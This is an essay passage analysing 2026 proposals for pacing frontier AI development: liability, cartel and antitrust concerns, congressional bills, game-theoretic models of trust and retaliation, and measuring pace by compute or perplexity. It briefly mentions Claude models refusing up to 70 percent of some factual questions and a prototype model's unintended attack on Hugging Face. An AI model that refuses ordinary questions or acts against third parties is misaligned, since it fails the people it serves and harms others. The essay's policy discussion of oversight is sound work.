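These numbers are invented, but their scale is plausible. Amodei warned that a botnet run by a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. Even so, the company might be unable to pay for such damage, because its value consists largely of profits that investors hope for, and the disaster could wipe those out just as the claims arrived.

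The threat of ruin probably deters companies a lot, and a defender of liability could argue that it deters them enough, particularly if executives might be prosecuted. But a company that would be ruined by one disaster loses nothing more from a disaster ten times larger, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the larger one rather than the smaller one. If AI killed everyone, no one could enforce liability at all.

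Lawsuits are also slow. Meta settled almost a decade after it began the self-governance schemes that Khan criticised. Even the full $18 billion would be less than a third of Meta's profit last year, which Townhall puts at more than $60 billion.

Agreed standards could also weaken liability, because a company that had followed them could argue in court that it had taken reasonable care. Sacks objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, and Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) accused the leading companies of wanting a liability shield. An agreement could avoid this by stating that compliance is not a defence.

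### The race to the top

Amodei himself has long argued that competition can improve safety. In his "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice and benefits from it, and its rivals then copy the practice so as not to lose out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic hired chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks candidates who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. He has sometimes seen the same thing happen with customers and the media, and he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

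This is plausible, since few people can do frontier research and companies compete hard for them. But it is one executive's account of his own company's good influence. He gives no numbers, and rivals may show interest in a practice without adopting it.

Two releases in July 2026 provide a small outside check. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* compared new models from Meta and SpaceXAI, two companies not known for good safety practices. Meta's evaluation report came close to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, while SpaceXAI's release may have violated SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. That law may be part of the reason Meta improved.

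Recruitment also favours safety practices that candidates can see and that harm a company less than losing those candidates would. Publishing a risk report meets both conditions, but delaying the most valuable training run by six months probably doesn't. The researchers who care most about safety may also gather at one company, leaving the others with staff who demand less. And as AI does more of the research, companies will depend less on the people whose preferences are supposed to restrain them.

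Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom as well as a race to the top, and he doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. He also accepts that his own strategy contains a tension, because a company has the most influence when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation that includes speed limits.

### How safety rules can protect the leaders

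A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. Anthropic can afford $200 million a year, but a start-up that had raised $100 million would run out of money in six months at that rate. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, and Amodei's plan covers only frontier companies, so the "three guys in a garage" in Townhall's example would be exempt at first.

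The burden would be heavier for companies just behind the leaders. Townhall named Meta as the most exposed, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A developer can't recall or monitor a model that anyone can download, so a standard that required monitoring after release might rule out such models. Critics therefore noticed that Anthropic had not signed a July letter supporting open models, although the industry's other big names had (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Its absence is consistent with the cartel theory, but a company that sincerely thought open models were dangerous wouldn't have signed either.

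Leading companies can also gain from deciding what counts as safe. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, pointed out that a company that helps set the threshold for release influences when a competitor's model can go on sale. This danger was the main objection to Amodei's plan from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after the essay, he called the proposal "a cartel by any other name" and offered two precedents.

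The first precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to the ratings of three firms, without publishing criteria for other firms to qualify. The three firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. According to Gomez, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. His other precedent is a European antitrust exemption that carmakers obtained in 1985 by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

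The rating agencies are the better comparison, because Anthropic pays Accenture much as bond issuers paid the agencies. But the agencies' history mainly shows the risk of letting a company choose and pay its own examiner, not that companies would be safer without examiners.

Gomez has a commercial interest of his own, because suspicion of American AI companies is good for Cohere's business. Cohere sells governments and businesses AI that no foreign company or government can switch off. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone until the end of the month. Cohere then received a "huge number of inbounds" from potential customers, its chief AI officer told the Observer (*Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst*, 2026). Gomez also doesn't share Zuckerberg's faith in the market.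 *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to lead on solutions, in consultation with industry.

Cooperation on safety can make products worse. Carmakers that had worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion, as Clubic recounted. A common AI standard could likewise turn from a minimum into a maximum, which would end the race to the top. An antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wrote of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

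Finally, a joint slowdown could save the leading companies a lot of money. Townhall put OpenAI's expected loss for this year at about $14 billion. If every leading company trained new models less often, each could spend less on research and sell its existing models for longer, which would be attractive even if the models were perfectly safe.

A limit on pace could also increase competition. If it applied only to the most capable models, companies further back could use the time to catch up. The limit would protect the leaders mainly if it also slowed the followers or came with requirements that only the leaders could meet. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic.

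### Whether the leaders could slow down alone

Sacks thinks the leading companies don't need anyone's cooperation to slow down. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman. In his view Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly, and by their own account their lead is growing, so they can slow down without losing it.

But two companies are enough for a prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic slows down alone, it may lose its place to OpenAI, even if every other company is far behind. Roger Alford, formerly second in command of the antitrust division, told Clubic that the labs want an exemption because none wants to disarm alone while its rivals advance at full speed. Sacks came close to conceding this when he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But an agreement between the two companies might be illegal. *The AI slowdown pact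 is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have since sued over an alleged one.

The critics' case also contains a tension. Customers can punish an unsafe company only if they can switch to a competitor, but the more easily they can switch, the more a company risks by delaying a better model for safety. Sacks's argument requires the leading companies to be secure enough to slow down, while Zuckerberg's requires them to fear losing customers. Both conditions can hold if buyers care more about reliability than capability, but nobody has shown that they do.

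### The suspicion about share offerings

Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Townhall called this "an unusual moment" to discover the need for rules. Neither company had ever made an annual profit, and investors pay more for a company whose competitors can't easily catch up. The Indian Express reported that the FTC's chairman was similarly suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The suspicion extends beyond the right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but also set out how safety talks should be structured in the meantime.

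The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and audits in 2023, as even The American Conservative noted, long before the listing. The Hugging Face attack and the employees' statement came in July 2026, which would have given him reason to write in September if his concern was sincere. Telling the public that your product might soon help bring down the internet also seems unlikely to help sell shares. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027, and Altman linked the delay to growing worries about safety. That counts somewhat against the theory, though companies postpone listings for many reasons and Altman had an obvious motive to give this one.

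A chief executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe may still prefer the remedy that suits their company. Examining what an agreement would do is therefore more useful than guessing why an executive wants it.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Several features would help to distinguish the two:

| Feature | Points to safety | Points to a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any developer that meets the requirements can join | The founders decide who joins |
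| Terms | The public can read the rules and the reasons for them | Only members know the rules |
| Costs | The leaders delay their own best models | Companies behind the leaders bear most of the cost |
| Topics | Members discuss tests, incidents and safeguards | Members discuss prices and launch dates |
| Doing more than required | Members can compete to be safer | Members discourage one another from going further |
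| New evidence | Limits change as the measured danger changes | Limits stay whatever the tests find |

Groups that otherwise favour light regulation accept some of these tests. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the authorities to look favourably on joint safety standards that are "open and nondiscriminatory". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would protect shared evaluation but treat any exchange of future innovation plans as highly suspect (a16z (2026)). Pacing would be hard to allow under that rule, because companies can't agree to limit their progress without discussing their plans. Sharing plans might raise less suspicion if each company gave them to an outside body instead of to its rivals. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes including governments and civil society in setting the standards.

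The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express. If talks among these three leaders produced rules for everyone else, their narrow membership would count against them. It is harder to judge whether the companies would give up anything commercially. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic would expect a cartel to offer its members. But Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and OpenAI paused training before either had assurance that its rivals would do the same.

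## The case for leaving coordination to governments

Aidan Gomez, who called Amodei's plan a cartel, wants governments to lead instead. So do many people who don't object to the companies' motives. They argue that even an honest private agreement would not be enough, because it would bind only the companies that sign it, last only as long as those companies want, and leave out the harm done to everyone else.

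### What a law adds

Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government fines any company that races 4 points, whatever its rival does. If the rival paces, racing now yields 6 instead of 10, while pacing yields 8. If the rival races, racing yields 0 instead of 4, while pacing yields 1. Each company does better by pacing either way, so it no longer has to trust the other or fear being the only one to slow down. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, a fine of 8 has the same effect.

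A law also covers companies that would never sign an agreement. Zuckerberg has already rejected a joint slowdown, and if the other leading companies slowed down alone, Meta could catch up. In October, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, similarly blamed the weakness of voluntary safeguards on the profit motive and a "collective action problem," according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

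Companies bargaining with one another will slow down only as far as it benefits them, which in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk range is not at all. Suppose a disaster would cost the companies $500 billion and everyone else $50 trillion. If the companies chose the agreement that was best for themselves, they would ignore 99 percent of the harm. A government can take all of the harm into account when it sets a limit, and voters can remove a government that doesn't.

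AI company executives don't answer to voters. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, many people praised its restraint. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) instead concluded that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

OpenAI itself once looked to governments for coordination. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a joint project, or that everyone could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capabilities. An international agency with inspection powers, like the one for nuclear energy, would back up the limit.

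### Amodei's proposals for a law

In September Amodei wanted companies to set standards while they waited for legislation, because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His second essay, published on November 30, is mostly about the legislation. Amodei named five principles, whose contents Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarised:

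1. Risk assessment. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Testing and auditing. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators. Companies would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
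5. Pacing. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction under control. People would use the time to study the new model, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

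A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, however fast the research became. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Neither would limit how much better each generation was. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. He is right if the wait is the only limit. The thresholds in the fifth principle would have to limit the improvement in each generation, and their effect depends on where they are set.

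Amodei also responded to two suspicions about what the companies want from Congress. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with both points in his commentary on the essay (2026), but doubted that the first three principles would constrain anyone. A company could game its risk reports. He pointed out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another, which he considers the real one. The major labs already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also wrote that the companies had not given the embedded evaluators all the promised access.

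Officials could impose consequences by blocking a model, but they would need to know when to do so. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that scientists can't reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models case by case could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the second principle, but a weaker one to a fixed waiting period, which applies without anyone having to judge the model.

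Mowshowitz also pressed Amodei on why he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason Amodei gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason against a unilateral pause, and Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support one including every relevant party. Amodei's other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of that belief in the essay.

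### OpenAI's thresholds

Altman had said in September that OpenAI most clearly needed governments for international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI published its own principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second is that a company should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

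OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. To go beyond the first threshold, a company would have to show that people could still monitor its models.

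A single number would be harder to argue over than a general judgment of danger. But companies would have to calculate it the same way on the same texts, and it can fail to reflect abilities a model gains from later training, such as practice at long tasks.

The statement calls for shared standards but does not specify who should enforce them. In a separate policy document, OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national requirements and acknowledges that voluntary commitments are not enough.

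### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

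| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Status | Trahan is revising a bill from July | Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
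| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use |
| Limit on pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator could set one |

The July version of FRONTIER applied to companies that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the revision. One of the main changes is that the new version would let more protective state laws stand, whereas the original would have barred states from adding obligations in several areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that Trahan was also adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

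The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Its tests before internal use might also have caught the prototype behind that attack, to which a rule covering only release would not have applied.

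Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if the act became law in January 2027, most of them would not take effect until July 2028, about ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a takeover of the internet.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think pacing is too weak. They have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

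### Governments can fail too

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's first essay. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics who fear a cartel, by contrast, think that rules would make the same companies richer. Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and in September he backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of principles that he described as "morally binding".

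His administration has also opposed state rules. In February it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

Yet the administration does intervene. It forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as effectively a formal version of current practice. So Trump's position is compatible with vetting individual models, but not with slowing the field.

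Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so around 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

Congress is also slow. In June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft that, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Since the election, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. This is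 a good reason for companies not to wait for public rules, though it doesn't show that such rules would fail once they existed.

Industry may also capture the rules. In October Anthropic's representatives quietly offered lawmakers a draft bill. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge for the order, and the bill would have overridden some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The proposal was very different from what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

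In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of putting its business interests before safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER. He also suggested that its emergency powers might be weak for an innocent reason, since a president could abuse stronger ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that worry, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. By the end of November Bullock was less forgiving. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and proposed drafting the bill that Amodei's essay describes to see whether the company supports it. Amodei says he intends to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

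Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A captured regulator could do more damage than a private cartel, because a regulator that listened only to Anthropic and OpenAI could stop Cohere from releasing a model, which the two companies can't do themselves.

Independent oversight also requires expertise, which is scarce outside the companies. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government will at first have to check companies itself because no market of independent private assessors exists yet. The government would then have to compete with those companies for staff.

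### Competition with China

A national law doesn't solve the coordination problem between countries. The United States can fine an American company for racing, but nobody can fine China for it. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, used this argument against varying state laws, warning that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Opponents of a slowdown make the same argument against federal limits.

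The usual answer is that a country with a lead has time for some caution. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A rule that set them back three months each year would use up a nine-month lead in three years if Chinese developers kept their speed. A lead of that size leaves time for a 90-day wait, but not for the full extra year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain.

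He would extend the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and supports three bills that would do so. Congress may attach provisions from them to the annual defence bill, and one would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The administration's policy has been less consistent. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

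The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on accidents. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a secure channel modelled on the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Either country could use such a line to warn the other that it had lost control of a system, but not to check whether the other had slowed down.

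## Whether rivals can trust and check one another

American AI companies face a problem similar to the one between the two countries. Each can announce that it has slowed down, but its rivals need a reason to believe it.

A company might rely on a rival's safety commitment because it trusts the rival's intentions or because it is confident that a violation would be detected. Company A might believe that B's chief executive is sincere without knowing what one of B's research teams started last week. If an inspector checks every day that B is keeping to a limit, A might rely on that limit even if it thinks the chief executive is a liar.

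In the stag hunt described earlier, with payoffs of 8, 7, 4 and 1, a company should pace only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose company A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival, B, will pace. An inspector whose reports are right 90 percent of the time then tells A that B is pacing. A can now be 79 percent sure, which is just enough. If A had started at 20 percent, the same report would have raised its confidence to only 69 percent, and A would still race. An inspector would have to be right at least 92 percent of the time to persuade a company that suspicious.

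### Retaliation as a substitute for trust

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 1, no amount of confidence in a rival helps if the companies choose only once. But AI companies choose again with every training run, so a company that cheats today may be worse off later. Suppose A and B pace until one of them races, after which both race forever. A company that cheats gains 2 in the first round (10 instead of 8) and loses 4 in every later round (4 instead of 8).

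Whether that is worth it depends on how much the company cares about the future. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The weight is low if the company is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. All the later rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, so cheating doesn't pay if

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

This assumes that B notices at once. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, A collects the extra 2 twice before the punishment starts, and the necessary weight rises to the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58. It keeps rising with the delay:

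| Rounds of cheating before retaliation starts | Smallest weight that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If a round lasts a month, the first row describes an evaluator on the premises who notices within a month, and the fourth a rival that learns nothing until a product appears half a year later. Delays of some months are realistic. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

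Retaliation must also harm the cheater, and B can punish A only while B is still a serious competitor. If automated research lets A turn a brief head start into a lead that B can never close, A goes on receiving 10 each round and B can't punish it. Let *q* be the chance that one round of cheating produces such a lead. Cheating then leaves A no better off only if δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/3, so once *q* exceeds two thirds, even the most patient company cheats. And 10 is a modest figure for permanent dominance of AI. If dominance were worth 100 a round, a *q* of just over 4 percent would be enough to tempt a very patient company to cheat. Above that point, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient company gives more weight to the future rounds in which it would dominate.

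Nobody knows the value of *q*, but a company's estimate of it may matter more than its opinion of its rivals' characters. The executives who talk most about recursive self-improvement presumably have the highest estimates.

### What people do in experiments

People in laboratory experiments often fail to cooperate even when the threat of retaliation should make cooperation worthwhile. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each repeated game had a fixed probability of continuing after each round, which corresponds to δ. When it ended, the players started another, usually with a new partner. They made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities.

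By their seventh game, 14 percent of players opened by cooperating when the game was too unlikely to continue for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation. When it was likely enough to continue, 49 percent did. So the threat of retaliation matters a lot, but about half the players didn't open by cooperating even when that threat could have sustained cooperation.

One reason is that the calculation above ignores the payoff of 1 that a company gets if it paces while its rival races. A player who is unsure of the other's strategy has to take that payoff into account. In one treatment with a continuation probability of 87.5 percent, 86 percent of players opened by cooperating. In another with the same probability, where a lone cooperator lost about ten times as much, only around a third did.

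If B either paces until A cheats or races whatever A does, Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula gives how sure A needs to be that B is the first kind of company before A paces. With the AI companies' payoffs and a δ of 0.5, A needs to be 60 percent sure. The threshold falls to 23 percent with a δ of 0.75 and to 8 percent with a δ of 0.9. Cooperation therefore requires less trust in a longer contest, but it still requires some.

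Trust also carried over from one partner to the next. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their last partner had done so, even though they were usually facing someone new.

Mistakes complicate retaliation. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 384 people played under six sets of conditions. In most of them, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of flipping to its opposite, and players couldn't see which move the other player had intended. Players still cooperated about as much as one would expect with perfect information. They became more tolerant, waiting for a second or third bad move before they retaliated, or returning to cooperation afterwards. These tolerant strategies made up 74 percent of play, compared with 47 percent without mistakes. But in an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, cooperation fell as players' information got noisier.

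An agreement on pacing would need some of that tolerance because evaluators will raise false alarms. But the laboratory errors were random, whereas a company that intends to cheat chooses what to hide and can call a violation a mistake.

Talking helps too, depending on what people can say. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had pairs play a pricing game whose second stage let a player punish a partner who had cheated in the first. When players could send only simple messages, cooperation jumped and then collapsed. When they could write freely, it recovered and lasted, and explicit threats to punish cheating did the most to establish it. The endorsements that the AI executives posted in September resemble the simple messages, since none of them mentioned what would happen to a company that broke ranks. (The players were colluding on prices,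 so the kind of talk that worked best is also the kind that worries antitrust lawyers.)

### Why these companies distrust one another

The leading American AI companies have a long shared history, much of it involving people who feared what someone else would do with AI. OpenAI began that way in 2015. In May, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and in December they and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

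The email became public through a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The court records also show how quickly the founders came to suspect one another. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. He reminded Musk of Musk's own worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the proposed structure could give Musk the same power. He also told Altman that he and co-founder Greg Brockman had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment during the negotiations. Musk left the board in early 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

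Other people who left OpenAI also founded competitors. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, left the same year and founded Thinking Machines. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that, after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Altman returned within days, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

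I would not infer too much from this. The letters were written during a fight over control, when people are at their most suspicious, and a company with a board, investors and thousands of employees may keep a promise that its founders would have broken in 2017. Former colleagues can also call each other. Still, the people who would have to reach an agreement have in several cases already decided once that they could not rely on each other.

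Secrecy makes this harder to repair. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. Companies also fear losing secrets through their staff. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI engineers to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

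### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards off. Both published their results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, though they made fewer things up.

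A competitor has the skill to test a rival's models and no wish to flatter the rival. But these tests covered models that customers could already use, so they could not have revealed a secret training run. The same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. The two companies could therefore cooperate on a narrow task during a commercial dispute, which is mildly encouraging.

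### Why computing power is a poor measure of pace

The traditional measure for a limit on pace is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. An inspector can estimate it without reading code. For example, if 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of capacity, they take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Purchase records, electricity use and cloud bills would help confirm the estimate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same figure.

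That figure now misses much of what matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute. Better algorithms explain the gap. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years and be just as dangerous.

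METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, also suggests that an inspector who only counted computing operations would have missed a rough doubling in the pace of progress. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

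The forum user backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that many proposals for international agreements assume inspectors can find every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model, which gets harder as the necessary cluster shrinks. Another user replied that a claim about "most" of the models leaves room for the very strongest to have used more computing power. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on the total computing power a company uses for research might therefore slow its research even if a cap on each model would not.

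Such a cap would need rules on what counts toward it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week in July. If an agreement exempted safety work, each company would have a reason to define safety work broadly.

### Measuring capability instead

OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is closer to what people worry about. It is a form of pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before further training turns it into an assistant.

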